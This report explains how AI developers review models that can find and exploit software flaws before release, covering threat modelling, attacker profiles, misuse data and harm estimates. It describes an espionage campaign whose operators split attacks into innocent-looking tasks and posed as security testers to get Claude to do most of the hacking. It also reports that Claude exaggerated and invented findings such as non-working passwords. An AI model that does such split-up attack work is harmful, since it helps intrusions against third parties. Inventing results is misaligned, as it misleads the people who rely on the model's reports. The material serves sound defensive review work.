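# Security review before releasing AI models with offensive capabilities: threat modelling, escalation criteria and risk owners

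## What the review decides and what it must contain

In a security review, an AI developer assesses, before releasing a model, whether the model's dangerous capabilities are adequately contained. Companies began publishing rules for these reviews in 2023. Since then, California has made part of the practice law, and the European Union has a code of practice for it. The most complete records are for models that can find and exploit software flaws, an ability that defenders want as much as intruders do.

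### One skill, two users

Such an ability is a dual-use capability, meaning that the same work by the model can serve either defence or attack. Suppose a model reads a web server's source code and finds a mistake in how the server handles memory. A maintainer who learns of the mistake can ship a fix the same week. An intruder who learns of it first has a zero-day, a flaw that the software's maker does not yet know about and so has not fixed. The intruder may then be able to break into any machine that runs the server.

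A chemistry test suggests that a model is unlikely to tell the two people apart and refuse only one of them. Scale AI, a data and evaluation company, ran roughly 30 models on DualChem, a set of 600 chemistry questions with ambiguous uses. According to FedScoop's *Scale publishes first AI benchmark through CAISSI partnership*, models that recognised a question as dual-use still answered it in most cases. Scale's researchers had expected refusals to depend on the balance of risk and benefit, but found no such relationship. These are the company's own results from another field, so they do not settle how models treat requests about software, but they are a reason not to rely on refusals to separate the two people.

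*Managing Misuse Risk for Dual-Use Foundation Models* (2025), draft guidelines from the US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), contains the nearest thing to an official definition of the models concerned. It defines a dual-use foundation model as one that has broad training data and at least tens of billions of parameters, and that performs well, or could easily be modified to perform well, at tasks that pose a serious risk to security, the economy or public health. One such task is automatically finding and exploiting software flaws across a wide range of targets. The definition still applies when a model is released with safeguards, so reviewers have to start from what the model can do without them.

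The initial developer is responsible for the decision because, according to NIST, it has the most insight into the model's design and baseline capabilities and controls how others first access it. The developer must decide before release because it loses much of that control afterwards. Users experiment and share what they find, and safeguards are often brittle. NIST notes that a model trained to decline a harmful request will often comply once someone rewords it.

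### The question under review

Reviewers decide whether a particular configuration of a model is acceptable for particular users under particular safeguards, not whether the model is safe in general. A configuration consists of the model version, the tools attached to it, the access tier (the level of use open to people who pass a stated check) and whether the weights are closed or open. Weights are the numbers a model learns in training, and anyone who has them has a copy of the model. The developer keeps control of closed weights, while anyone can download open weights.

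A developer could release the same model in three configurations. In a public chat window without tools, the model can explain a flaw in code that a user pastes in, and the developer can log the exchange, block it and close the account. With a debugger, a decompiler and the ability to run code, the model may do significantly better at hacking tasks, so a low score for the chat version is weak evidence about the version with tools. The developer might reasonably offer the version with tools only to vetted security firms. If the developer publishes the weights, it can no longer log or block what people do with their copies or close their accounts, and users can retrain the model to stop refusing requests.

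A developer can return users of a hosted model to an earlier version or switch the model off, but it cannot take back published weights. NIST warns that once other people have copies of the weights, the options for rolling back the release or preventing further sharing are severely limited. It therefore suggests that developers consider offering a model through their own servers first and studying its effects before they publish the weights. It also suggests starting with a small audience, such as cybersecurity professionals who can fix bugs before the model reaches everyone else.

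Whether a release is acceptable also depends on uplift, the increase in success, speed or scale that the model gives an attacker over the tools already available. Some attackers already have tools that serve them better than a language model would, so reviewers who find that the model can write a working exploit must also show what that changes and for which attackers.

The review may also weigh benefits, and the reasoning here can become loose. *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies* (2025), a comparison of company rules by METR, a research organisation that evaluates AI models, quotes a Google DeepMind passage on models that have reached a misuse threshold. The passage allows the company to treat the security of the weights as acceptable if it judges that the benefits of releasing them openly outweigh the risks. This position is defensible, but it lets a developer proceed without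 meeting its recommended level of security, so the file should contain the full comparison of benefits and risks as well as the result.

### Use inside the company

Before any customer uses a model, the developer's staff test it and run copies of it as agents, systems that carry out long tasks with little supervision. Three US agencies, NIST, NSA and CISA, treat this stage as dangerous in itself. Their *Key Practices for Incident Readiness and Response* (2026) is voluntary guidance for organisations that train or evaluate such agents. It calls them "super intelligence" agents because a recent executive order imposed that term on federal documents, according to ExecutiveGov's *NIST, NSA, CISA Issue AI Incident Response Practices*. The agencies advise developers to design controls assuming that agents will frequently find and exploit misconfigurations. According to National Law Review's *When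 the AI Agent Goes Off-Script*, they also recommend a structured risk assessment before a training run, an evaluation or a deployment, with work starting or resuming only when leadership is satisfied.

Internal use is a deployment with its own users, tools and safeguards, and it needs its own review. Company rules cover it unevenly. OpenAI's main safety policy, the Preparedness Framework, covers significant agents deployed only internally if they substantially advance the frontier of capability. OpenAI's *Frontier Governance Framework*, which the company uses to meet its legal duties, covers internal deployments only "in some cases" and only for risks that arise when a model circumvents oversight. That wording might not cover an employee who misused an unreleased model to attack a third party. A reviewer at OpenAI would have to check which policy covers the use at hand.

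### The order of work

NIST sets out seven objectives for managing misuse risk, from identifying the risk to disclosing how the developer handled it. For a single release decision, the work consists of eight steps.

1. Scope. The team fixes the configuration, the users and the harms that count. OpenAI's definition of severe harm, for instance, includes a material contribution to more than 50 deaths or $1 billion in damage from a single incident.
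2. Attacker profiles. Each describes a possible misuser by skill, resources, aims, access and tolerance of risk.
3. Harm scenarios. Each traces a path from one attacker to one specific harm and marks the steps at which the model would help. Profiles and scenarios together form the threat model. (NIST's term "threat profile" joins an attacker and a scenario in one record.)
4. Tests. Cheap automated tests come first, since they can show that a model lacks an ability. Where they leave doubt, the team moves to slower and more realistic ones.
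5. Threshold. The team compares the results with the capability threshold, a level of ability set in advance at which stronger safeguards become compulsory.
6. Safeguards. The team puts refusals, filters, monitoring and access limits in place, has skilled people try to defeat them, and estimates the residual risk, meaning what remains.
7. Decision. The developer releases the configuration, narrows it, delays it or drops it. NIST recommends a margin of safety, wider where the harm is more severe or the estimate less certain.
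8. Conditions for reopening. The team writes down which new facts would undo the decision.

Much of the review's value depends on the order of its steps. NIST recommends listing attackers and scenarios before training starts, with forecasts that draw on similar models already in use. A team that writes its scenarios after seeing the test results can, even without dishonesty, describe only the dangers it has already ruled out. Thresholds can shift in the same way, so they have to be written before the tests, even though the results are compared with them afterwards. NIST also places protection against theft before measurement, and advises against developing a model that relies on secrecy for its safety until the developer has sufficiently reduced the risk of a break-in.

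If the team adds a safeguard at the sixth step, someone has to go back and attack the system with that safeguard in place before the decision. GovAI's *Technical Safeguards Against Extreme Misuse of AI*, a research report of August 2026, describes evaluations before deployment as informing both the conditions of release and the design of the safeguards. A bad test result may therefore lead to a smaller access tier or a better filter, and a review that could only approve or reject the release would exclude most of the useful outcomes.

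### The review file

For each recommended practice, NIST lists records that could show whether a developer carried it out. The ten documents below come from merging those lists and adding the written justification that OpenAI's rule requires. The warning signs in the last column are inferences from each document's purpose.

| Document | What it must show | Sign that it is missing or empty |
|---|---|---|
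| Scope statement | Model version, tools, access tier, users, open or closed weights | It refers to "the model" with no version and no tools |
| Threat model | Attackers and scenarios, why the team chose them, how it will add new ones | One generic "bad actor", or a date later than the tests |
| Risk assessment | Likelihood and impact for each scenario, measured against existing tools, with the uncertainty | No baseline, so nobody can work out the uplift |
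| Plan | Thresholds, the safeguards each one requires, and concrete steps if those safeguards fail | The thresholds appear for the first time beside the results |
| Theft assessment | Who might steal the weights, and what happened when testers tried to break in | A list of security certificates and no account of an attempt |
| Test record | Tasks for each scenario, results, a method that others can repeat, and the limits of the evidence | A score without the prompts, tools or computing budget behind it |
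| Safeguard record | Each safeguard, and the goal, skill, time and access of the people who attacked it | A list of filters that nobody tried to defeat |
| Decision record | Residual risk for each deployment, why it is acceptable, and which risk owner (the person who answers for it) approved it | The same paragraph serves every configuration, or no name appears |
| Reopening conditions | Foreseeable facts that would void the justification | A general promise to keep monitoring |
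| Monitoring and response plan | How the developer will notice misuse on each distribution channel, who acts, and what stops meanwhile | A plan for open weights that depends on the developer's own logs |

Outsiders should be careful about drawing conclusions from gaps in what a company publishes. NIST accepts that some records are too sensitive for general release and that a developer may share them only with national security authorities. It also lets a developer replace a recommended practice with another if the developer documents why the substitute works at least as well. When a company has published little, outsiders should ask for a list of the documents, their dates and the people outside the review team who have read them.

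### What starts a review

OpenAI's Preparedness Framework has an unusually detailed set of triggers among the policies METR compares. The company applies it to every frontier model that it plans to deploy externally, to agents that substantially advance the frontier, and to updated models with an unexpectedly large gain in ability. The framework also covers significant changes in how people can use an existing model, such as enabling fine-tuning (further training on a customer's own data), releasing weights or adding significant features. New tools and new access tiers count as changes of this kind. In every case, the framework applies only if there is a plausible chance that the deployment reaches a threshold whose risks no existing safeguards report covers. The developer has to make that judgement before any review begins, and a prudent developer records it.

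Companies differ on how large a gain in performance should trigger a new assessment. Google DeepMind sets no number and reassesses a model that shows "meaningful new capabilities or a material increase in performance". Naver, the South Korean internet company, aims to evaluate its systems every quarter, and sooner if performance has risen sixfold. Version 2.2 of Anthropic's policy, since replaced, called for a full assessment after a fourfold gain in effective computing power on tests relevant to the risks, or after six months' worth of improvements in fine-tuning and elicitation (testers' efforts to bring out what a model can do). Outsiders can check a number more easily than a phrase like "material increase", but a general measure of progress may miss a sudden jump in one skill, such as hacking. The safest rule would therefore use both a numerical threshold and a qualitative one.

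A review can go out of date even when the model has not changed, because users keep finding better ways to work with it. OpenAI says it will decide every six months whether to update its report on its most capable models. The exceptions include models whose capabilities have not materially changed and models it plans to replace in less than a month. The first exception is risky if OpenAI applies it to any model whose weights are unchanged. OpenAI treats any single round of elicitation as a lower bound on what a model can do, and by that logic a new technique for getting more out of an old model counts as a change in its capabilities.

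Incidents also reopen a review. OpenAI lists a serious incident among the events that could undermine its grounds for accepting a risk. The three agencies go somewhat further. They want developers to verify and strengthen containment before agents resume work, and they treat near-misses as possible evidence of gaps in the controls.

### Where the practice came from, and whom it binds

METR introduced the idea of a published frontier safety policy in 2023. Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Policy followed that September, and METR's *Published company policies* now lists versions of it up to 3.4, so a citation is of little use without a version number. Sixteen companies promised such policies at the AI Seoul Summit in May 2024, and four more joined later. By December 2025, twelve companies had published one. METR found measures to limit misuse after deployment in all twelve, but capability thresholds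 and conditions for halting deployment in only nine each, and a commitment to full elicitation, which means testing for the most a model can do, in seven.

The US standards agency NIST released its first draft guidance on misuse in July 2024 and a second draft, *Updated Guidelines for Managing Misuse Risk for Dual-Use Foundation Models*, in January 2025. It invited comments on the second draft until 15 March 2025. No final version appears to exist. Digital Policy Alert's regulation tracker entry, *National Institute of Standards and Technology updated guidelines on managing misuse risk*, records that the consultation closed but lists no adoption since. The draft is still useful as a checklist, and NIST always meant it to be voluntary.

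Later federal texts on the subject are also voluntary for developers. An executive order of early June 2026 led to a framework for testing advanced models' hacking abilities before release. Stanciuc (2026), in *US finalises voluntary tests for AI models’ hacking powers*, reported its completion that August, weeks after rogue agents had broken into real companies, and noted that the government was inviting laboratories to take part, not compelling them. The practices that the three agencies published in October are voluntary too.

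Binding rules come from California and the European Union. California's SB 53 has been in force since 1 January 2026, according to TensorFeed, a news site. It requires a "large frontier developer" to write, publish and comply with a framework for its frontier models. The framework must describe how the company sets thresholds for catastrophic risk, and how it reviews its assessments and safeguards when it decides to deploy a model or "use it extensively internally". The law leaves much of the framework's content to the company, so a vague framework is easier to comply with than a precise one.

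Signatories to the EU Code of Practice for general-purpose AI undertake to define measurable tiers of risk, including at least one the model has not yet reached, and to proceed with development, sale or use only if they determine that the risks are acceptable. These commitments apply only to signatories, but the AI Act, the law behind the Code, binds providers of general-purpose models with systemic risk whether or not they sign.

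OpenAI addresses both regimes in its Frontier Governance Framework, published on 28 May (OpenAI, 2026). The company keeps its Preparedness Framework for practices that go beyond current law, so a reviewer there needs to know which document contains each commitment. More state rules may follow. The Institute for Security and Technology's *Democratic Governance of Frontier AI* lists New York's RAISE Act and Illinois's SB 315 among the recent and pending laws that OpenAI wants Congress to codify nationally. Neither regime would require the review described here if a developer is too small for SB 53's framework duty and its model falls outside the EU's systemic-risk class, even if that model can find zero-days.

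## Describing realistic attackers

Anyone who designs a test of a hacking model has to decide how much time, money, help and prior knowledge to give the person using it. The phrase "a malicious actor" doesn't specify any of these. If a model breaks into a practice system in 2% of its attempts, and each attempt is independent, an attacker who can make five attempts has about a 10% chance of getting in, and one who can make a hundred has about an 87% chance. A team that hasn't specified the attacker could report either figure for the same model.

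Published safety policies often leave the attacker vague. Zhang (2026), in *Toward a Threat Actor Profiling Taxonomy for Pre-Release Risk Management*, collected descriptions of attackers from twelve developers' policies as of April 2026. Zhang found no description of a cyber attacker in five of them (Anthropic, Cohere, Naver, Nvidia and xAI). G42, a technology company in Abu Dhabi, mentions "a determined actor". Microsoft separates low-skilled attackers from well-resourced experts without explaining either label. Magic, which builds coding models, gives the most specific description, a talented computer science undergraduate with three months and $1 million of computing power. A test team could recruit such people and give them that budget.

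Vague descriptions of attackers also make other promises hard to check. OpenAI says it tries to approximate the high end of what attackers could get out of a model, but outsiders cannot tell whether it succeeded until they know which attackers it means.

### Six attributes

Zhang's paper proposes describing each attacker by six attributes and choosing a tier for each. Zhang wrote it mainly for developers of open-weight models, who cannot correct a mistaken assumption after release, but recommends the practice for every kind of release.

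| Attribute | What it measures | Lowest and highest tiers | What it changes in a test |
|---|---|---|---|
| Technical sophistication | Ability to use, host, extend or modify an AI model | Types prompts into an existing interface; achieves what the field thought impossible | How hard testers push the model, from rewording prompts to retraining it |
| Prior domain knowledge | Expertise in the harmful field that the attacker has without AI | None; intuitive mastery | Which subtasks testers solve in advance because this attacker would not need help with them |
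| Organisational capacity | Structure of the group around the attacker | One person or a handful; an institution of 100 or more | Whether one person works in one session or several people divide the work over many |
| Operational infrastructure | Physical and digital assets already at hand | Public resources; large permanent facilities | Which software and equipment the test environment contains |
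| Financial capacity | Money available to acquire what is missing | Under $1,000; over $10 million | How much testers may spend |
| Time horizon | Length of the whole effort, including preparation | Under a day; over six months | How long the test runs, and how much time users get to learn the environment |

Zhang adapted the tiers for most attributes from existing theories and standards, such as models of how people acquire skill and how terrorist groups organise. The tiers for money and time are based on data. The money tiers draw mainly on a study of forty terrorist plots in Western Europe between 1994 and 2013, nearly all of which cost less than $50,000. Zhang checked the boundaries against current prices for computing, laboratory space and malware.

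The data on time are weaker for cyber attacks. Zhang relies on figures from the security company Mandiant for how long intruders stay in a network before someone detects them (a median of 14 days in 2025). An intruder who spent four months preparing and one week inside the network would count as a one-week attacker in Mandiant's data and a four-month attacker under Zhang's definition. Zhang acknowledges the mismatch and treats the figures as rough proxies. A reviewer who uses the tiers should therefore ask separately how long the attacker would prepare.

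Zhang uses two examples to show why a single label such as "moderately capable" is inadequate. One attacker is a radicalised microbiology graduate who works alone in a shared university laboratory, with less than $1,000 and several months. The other is a criminal group of five people with between $50,000 and $1 million, who want a payoff within a week. The microbiologist already has the knowledge, so Zhang would test whether the model helps with planning, using participants with doctoral training instead of second-year students. The criminals know little about their targets. For them, Zhang would measure whether the model speeds up research on a target and lowers the expertise needed for an attack, and would run several linked sessions to reflect how a group works.

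Zhang wants developers to publish their attacker profiles in advance and to state, with each model's test results, how the tests addressed all six attributes. A team that has published a profile that gives the attacker a week and $50,000 cannot later present a one-hour test as evidence about that attacker.

The taxonomy's tiers allow 12,500 combinations, and Zhang gives no procedure for choosing the few that deserve a test. The tiers are also hard to apply consistently, as Zhang's own examples show. Zhang describes the microbiologist as having little experience beyond consumer chat tools, yet assigns a tier of technical sophistication meant for people who run their own copy of a model. Zhang also puts the criminal group, which rents its infrastructure, in a tier meant for attackers who own theirs. Two reviewers could easily code the same attacker differently, so each tier in a profile needs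 a sentence explaining why it was chosen.

Zhang designed the attributes to capture attackers' capabilities, so they leave out motives. Two groups with identical tiers would behave differently if one wanted a ransom and the other wanted to shut down a hospital and did not mind being caught. A complete profile therefore also needs the attacker's aim, tolerance of risk, and means of access to the model. The taxonomy does not settle how much risk is acceptable or how a developer should stage a release, which Zhang leaves for later work.

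### Simpler scales

The UK AI Security Institute, a government body that tests advanced models, sorts cyber tasks into four levels by the experience a person would need to complete them: technical non-expert, apprentice, practitioner and expert. In the institute's *Frontier AI Trends Report*, an apprentice has less than a year of experience and an expert typically has more than ten. The institute found that models completed half of the apprentice tasks on average, up from just over 10% in early 2024, and that in 2025 a model completed an expert task for the first time.

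A scale like this makes it easy to track progress from one model to the next, but it grades the model's work and gives little information about which attackers would benefit. A novice using a model that can do expert tasks may not know which task to set or recognise when an answer is wrong, while a professional may learn nothing new from the same model but finish in a tenth of the time. Reviewers therefore need attacker profiles to work out what a model's level means for each user.

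RAND, a US research organisation, grades attackers on a five-tier scale, which it built to assess who might steal a model's weights. Each tier fixes headcount, knowledge, equipment, money and time together. According to Zhang, the second tier covers one person who is proficient in information security and has a few weeks, up to $10,000 and personal equipment. A scale like this is quick to use, but it works badly for people like the microbiologist, who has plenty of knowledge and time but almost no money.

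RAND's scale helps reviewers see that misuse and theft may involve different people. In its policy, Google DeepMind expects attackers with low to medium resources to gain the most from its models' help with chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapons, but considers them unlikely to be a serious threat to the model weights. A developer that used one profile for both misuse and theft would either overstate novices' ability to steal the model or overlook professional thieves. Reviewers can reasonably sort attackers with a simple scale first, then complete all six attributes only for those who could change the decision.

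### What observed misuse says about attackers

Reported attackers range from state-linked groups to criminals with little technical skill. Meserole (2026), in *The AI Security Landscape*, told a US House subcommittee that groups linked to China, Iran, Russia and North Korea had used advanced AI agents throughout their operations, and that relatively unsophisticated criminals were also making money with AI. Meserole runs the Frontier Model Forum, an industry body backed by large AI developers. Anthropic's *Detecting and countering misuse of AI* (2025) describes a criminal with only basic coding skills who sold AI-generated ransomware.

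The largest data set comes from *Mapping AI-enabled cyber threats*, in which Guru, Moix and Klein (2026) studied 832 accounts that Anthropic, their employer, had banned for malicious cyber activity between March 2025 and March 2026. They summarised each account's activity and matched it to MITRE ATT&CK, a public catalogue of tactics and techniques that attackers have used in real incidents. This gave 13,873 observations covering 482 techniques and all 14 of the catalogue's tactics.

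They also gave each account a risk score out of 100. Up to 35 points are for the attacker (intent, skill, attempts to avoid detection and other intelligence about them), up to 35 for how far the model could enable the harm, and up to 30 for actual or potential consequences. Claude itself graded the attackers' technical skill from their prompts and use of tools.

Most of the attackers used Claude to prepare. About 69% sought help with developing tools, mainly malware, and 84% with avoiding detection. Only 54 of the 832 accounts (6.5%) used it to move between machines inside a network they had already entered. These 54 had an average score of 56.4, compared with 46.8 for all accounts, and no other activity was as strongly associated with a high score.

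Several traditional signs of a dangerous attacker were weak. Skill had a correlation of only 0.28 with the rest of the score, accounting for about 8% of the variation, and the number of techniques had a correlation of 0.27. The typical account used 16 techniques, a breadth that Guru and colleagues say might have signalled a well-resourced operation five years earlier. The choice of interface did not help identify dangerous attackers either, since 80% of the attackers used Claude Code, Anthropic's coding agent, and those who used only chat had similar risk profiles. Guru and colleagues conclude that it matters more whether the attacker uses the model for hands-on work inside a victim's network and whether the attacker has built software that lets the model carry out many stages of an attack by itself.

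These conclusions are plausible, but the score is Anthropic's own judgement of risk, not an independent measure of damage. Anthropic's method gives a high risk weight to activities such as moving through a network, which may partly explain their link to high scores. The weak link between skill and risk applies only to attackers whom Anthropic caught. If the most skilled and dangerous attackers are also the best at hiding, the sample understates that link.

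The finding about skill is also weaker evidence against Zhang's taxonomy than it seems. Guru and colleagues mostly measured hacking skill, while Zhang's "technical sophistication" means skill at using AI. Its third tier is for people who build automated workflows around a model, so a mediocre hacker could reach it. Reviewers should therefore grade the two skills separately, because an attacker with little hacking knowledge and good automation could be more dangerous than either grade alone suggests.

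### The espionage campaign of 2025

One account in the data had the maximum score of 100. It belonged to an operation that Anthropic detected in mid-September 2025 and disclosed that November in *Disrupting the first reported AI-orchestrated cyber espionage campaign* (2025). Anthropic attributed the campaign to a Chinese state-sponsored group, which targeted about 30 organisations, including technology companies and government agencies. Anthropic confirmed a handful of successful intrusions.

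The operators chose the targets and built software that divided each attack into small tasks for Claude. Each task looked legitimate on its own, and the operators claimed to be security firm employees testing defences. Anthropic estimates that Claude did 80 to 90% of the tactical work. Human operators approved important decisions, such as whether to start exploiting a flaw and which data to take. In one sequence that Anthropic describes, Claude worked for one to four hours and the human operator for two to ten minutes.

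Most of the group's tools were ordinary open-source security software. Guru and colleagues counted 30 techniques, fewer than several low-risk accounts in their data used. Claude mainly provided labour, which let a few people run several intrusions at once. A test of only whether the model could find an unusually difficult flaw would have missed this benefit. Claude also exaggerated its findings and sometimes invented them, for example by claiming to have passwords that did not work, so the operators had to check its results. Reviewers should subtract that checking time when they estimate what a model adds.

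Anthropic inferred that less experienced and less well-funded groups might now be able to run attacks on this scale. The campaign alone was weak evidence for that, because the group behind it was well resourced and professionally coordinated, but later cases give more support. *Phishing, weapons and spying* (Hindustan Times, 2026) reports that financially motivated attackers breached a software provider in 2026 and took data belonging to about 200 of its customers in about 34 hours, and that Anthropic said AI agents did nearly all of the work.

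### What a company cannot see

Nearly all of this evidence comes from Anthropic studying its own users, and the company notes that it can see only how people use Claude. Its data omits attackers who run open-weight models on private computers and customers whose misuse of Claude goes undetected. Guru and colleagues narrowed the sample further by keeping only accounts with enough detail to match to the catalogue.

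Published case studies are more selective still. Anthropic's *Detecting and countering misuse of AI* (2026) covers operations that the company disrupted between December 2025 and August 2026. Anthropic chose the most notable and novel cases and warned that they "aren't typical misuse", according to WDBO, a Florida radio station. CyberScoop (2026) concluded from the report that AI has removed the skill advantage that state hackers once had over lone criminals. The cases can show that some criminals now work as state teams do, but not how many do, or that the gap has closed for everyone else.

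Reports of misuse are good evidence that a type of attacker exists, but a lack of reports is poor evidence that it does not. A lack of reports is least informative for open-weight releases, because attackers leave no records with the developer. Zhang notes that major developers of open-weight models, such as DeepSeek and MiniMax, have also published little about the attackers they expect. Reviewers of such models have to rely more on cases from hosted services, investigations by security firms and tests with the safeguards removed.

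### Three profiles for one model

The table below applies these ideas to a hypothetical model that can find and exploit software flaws. The criminal group profile follows Zhang's example. The other settings are illustrative, and a real review would have to justify each one. All three profiles describe people who intend harm, so a model that attacks without a malicious user needs separate treatment.

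| | Novice alone | Small criminal group | State team |
|---|---|---|---|
| Skill | Uses a chat window and knows little about security | Builds workflows around a model and knows common methods, but not the target | Builds its own software around the model and employs experts |
| Resources | One person, under $1,000, a few weeks | Five people, $50,000 to $1 million, under a week | More than 100 people, over $10 million, six months or more |
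| Aim and tolerance of risk | Quick money or attention; careless about being caught | Ransom or data to sell; moves to an easier target if blocked | Intelligence; patient and anxious to stay hidden |
| Access to the model | One ordinary account | Several accounts, some fake or stolen | Front companies, stolen accounts, open weights or stolen weights |
| What the model adds | Knowledge and working code that the novice could not produce | Speed, and more victims for the same effort | Labour, so that the same staff can run more operations at once |
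| Safeguard that matters most | Refusals and filters that still work when the user rewords a request | Identity checks, and monitoring that connects related accounts | Detection of long operations made up of innocent-looking tasks, strict vetting, and protection of the weights |
| Test that follows | Untrained volunteers attempt tasks in the chat version, half with the model and half with existing tools | Practitioners with tools and a realistic budget work over several sessions; testers compare time and cost per target with and without the model | Professionals run a long exercise on a simulated network; testers count the hours of human work saved, after time spent checking the model's claims |

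A good result for one attacker profile may mean little for another. If the volunteers do no better with the model than with existing tools, the developer has evidence that the chat version adds little for novices but has learned nothing about the state team, which does not need basic instruction and would use different software. Similarly, a filter that blocks obvious requests for malware may stop many novices but barely affect a team that divides its work into routine tasks.

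Publishing a model's weights leaves the profiles in the table unchanged but empties most of the safeguards row, because the developer cannot monitor users or stop them from removing the model's refusals. A developer considering open weights should therefore run all three tests on a version of the model that does not refuse.

The table does not show how likely each attacker is to succeed or how much damage would follow. For that, the team has to trace the steps from each profile to a specific harm.

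### Common faults in profiles

Some developers describe only the least or the most capable attackers. According to Zhang's survey, Amazon's policy on chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons describes only attackers without subject expertise, and the only cyber attackers Google DeepMind's policy describes are well-resourced state actors. Recent cases fall between these extremes. Prothom Alo's *Anthropic disrupts bioweapons research efforts, Russian hacking, Chinese Claude misuse* describes five cases in which scientists used Claude in ways that could support biological weapons development. A test with untrained volunteers would not show how much a model helps such scientists. CyberScoop mentions a group of Chinese undergraduates who ran an operation producing exploits and fit neither the novice nor the state profile. A review with room for only three attacker profiles should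 include at least one between novice and state actor.

At least one attacker profile should cover fraudulent and stolen accounts, since the others assume that attackers use honest ones. CNA's *Anthropic disrupts Russian, Chinese AI campaigns targeting its Claude models* (2026) reports Anthropic's allegation that operators linked to Alibaba used more than 3,500 fraudulent accounts to copy Claude's abilities. Alibaba did not immediately respond to a request for comment. Someone who wanted to break into computers could get past account checks in the same way. The developer should ask testers to apply for restricted access under a false identity and to measure how much they can do with a stolen account before anyone notices.

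Insiders are easy to miss for a similar reason. Zhang's taxonomy includes them only as an example of privileged infrastructure, so a reviewer could complete all six attributes without considering an employee. Anthropic's 2025 misuse report describes a fraudulent employment scheme from North Korea, and a similar scheme could target AI developers or the security firms they vet. An attacker employed by either might have a legitimate account, access to the most capable version of the model and a plausible reason to use it. A useful test for this profile is whether the developer monitors its own staff and vetted customers as closely as it monitors the public.

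Profiles also go out of date. Guru and colleagues found that the share of attackers with at least a medium risk score rose from 33.5% in the first half of their study to 56.1% in the second. They say better detection may explain part of the rise, but they also saw more attackers with low or moderate skill using Claude during live operations. A novice profile from early 2025 would now be too narrow if it assumed that novices use AI only to prepare attacks.

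The developer should date every profile, list the evidence for it, and name someone to check it against new threat intelligence before each release. Zhang allows revisions but wants the profiles finalized before each evaluation. If new evidence arrives during testing, the team should keep the original profile and its results, write a new version, and repeat the affected tests.

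## Turning attacker profiles into harm scenarios and estimates

A harm scenario extends an attacker profile by describing whom the attacker would target, which steps they would take, how much harm would follow and what stops them from causing it today. "Criminals could use the model for ransomware" includes none of these details, so a test team would not know which victim to simulate or which steps to try.

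The table below gives the small criminal group from the earlier profiles a scenario, with invented details.

| Part of the scenario | Entry |
|---|---|
| Attacker | Five people with $50,000 to $1 million and less than a week, who know common methods but not the target |
| Target | A manufacturer with 150 employees and nobody watching the network at night |
| Steps | Choose a victim; get in with a stolen password; exploit a flaw in the server that controls the network; copy the customer records without setting off an alarm; encrypt the files and the backups |
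| Harm | Lost production, recovery costs and perhaps a ransom, about $2 million in total |
| Limit today | Nobody in the group can write a working exploit for the server, and they cannot hire someone who can within a week |

The last row shows reviewers where a model could make a difference. CSIS's *Substantive Frontier Model Evaluation for Beginners*, a 2026 primer from a Washington think tank, compares a harm to a gate and an attacker's existing skills, money and materials to the rungs of a ladder towards it. The gate's height represents how hard the harm is for this attacker to bring about, not how severe it would be. A model can add some rungs while others are still missing. For example, it may help someone design an experiment with a virus without supplying the biological materials. That help could be enough for a well-equipped laboratory to cause the harm, but still leave a novice far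 from being able to.

According to the primer, evaluators should state the harm, the attacker's starting point, the bottleneck that the model weakens, and the resulting change in speed or scale. They should also state what human work and physical limits remain, and whether defenders gain from the same skill. The table above has no entries for these last two points. A team should add both, because either could lower its estimate of the harm.

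### Finding the bottleneck

A bottleneck is the step that most limits how often the whole attack succeeds. *A Framework for Evaluating Emerging Cyberattack Capabilities of AI* (Rodriguez, Popa and colleagues at Google DeepMind, 2025) brought bottleneck analysis into the testing of AI models. It starts from the argument that the main cyber risk from advanced models is that they could make the expensive stages of an attack cheap. Finding a zero-day can take experts months, which keeps most criminals out. If a model did much of that work, more of them could afford it. A high score on a hacking puzzle does not show whether a model has lowered the cost of an attack, because nobody has worked out what the same skill costs an attacker today.

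Rodriguez and colleagues began with more than 12,000 real instances in which attackers had tried to use AI, from Google's own threat intelligence. They combined these with records of past breaches and chose seven types of attack chain that were common, severe and likely to benefit from AI:

- phishing
- malware, including ransomware
- denial of service, which overwhelms a service with traffic
- man-in-the-middle attacks, which intercept communications
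- SQL injection, which slips database commands into a website's input fields
- zero-day attacks
- cross-site scripting, which plants malicious code in web pages

They compared this collection to the basket of goods that economists use to measure inflation. As models improve, a developer can price the same attacks again and see which phases have become cheaper.

Ten offensive security experts at Google studied thirteen major attacks, including Stuxnet, WannaCry, SolarWinds and the Equifax breach, to estimate what each phase costs without AI. Each expert took two attacks and estimated the working days and direct expenses that a typical Google security expert would need to repeat each phase. A second expert then estimated or commented on each case. Rodriguez and colleagues converted the days into dollars, using a salary of $500,000, and counted any phase that made up at least 10% of the total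 as a bottleneck.

| Phase | What the attacker does | Average share of the cost | Cases in which it was a bottleneck |
|---|---|---|---|
| Weaponization | Builds the malware or exploit | 36% | 9 |
| Reconnaissance | Researches the target | 19% | 7 |
| Actions on objectives | Steals, encrypts or destroys | 18% | 5 |
| Exploitation | Uses the flaw to break in | 10% | 4 |
| Delivery | Gets the attack to the target | 8% | 4 |
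| Command and control | Directs the infected machines | 6% | 3 |
| Installation | Secures lasting access | 3% | 2 |

These results suggest that a developer should first test whether its model helps people build attack tools and research targets. However, the averages are sensitive to outliers. Excluding SolarWinds lowers the average cost of actions on objectives from $525,000 to $16,500. The 10% rule also sets a low bar for bottlenecks. If an attack's costs were split evenly over seven phases, each phase would account for about 14% and count as a bottleneck.

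The choice of attacker matters more. The experts estimated the effort a skilled Google employee would need to repeat famous, high-impact attacks. A novice might get stuck at a phase that such an employee finishes in an afternoon, so a team cannot copy these percentages into a scenario about novices. The steps that take the most effort are also not always the most likely to fail. An attacker might spend months building a tool that nearly always works, then fail at an easy step because an employee ignores a phishing email. A team should record both how much effort each step takes and how often it fails.

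Rodriguez and colleagues matched 50 unpublished hacking challenges to the bottlenecks and tested Gemini 2.0 Flash on them. The scores are now only of historical interest, but others have built on the method. *Toward Quantitative Modeling of Cybersecurity Risks Due to AI Misuse* (Murray, Quarks and colleagues, December 2025) expands the seven attack types into full sequences of steps and estimates the chance of success at each step. *Open Problems in AI Risk Modeling* (2026), a workshop report, lists that study among the field's foundations and recommends such models for finding bottleneck steps.

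### From steps to a yearly figure

Murray and colleagues estimate harm from four factors:

Expected yearly harm = number of attackers × attempts per attacker per year × chance of success × damage per success

The chance of success is the product of the chances of the individual steps, because the attacker has to complete all of them.

Suppose the criminal group's five steps have chances of success of 0.9, 0.5, 0.2, 0.6 and 0.8. All numbers in this example are invented. The product is 0.0432, so about 4.3% of attempts succeed. If 100 such groups each make two attempts a year, about 8.6 attempts succeed. If each success causes $2 million of harm, the expected harm is about $17 million a year.

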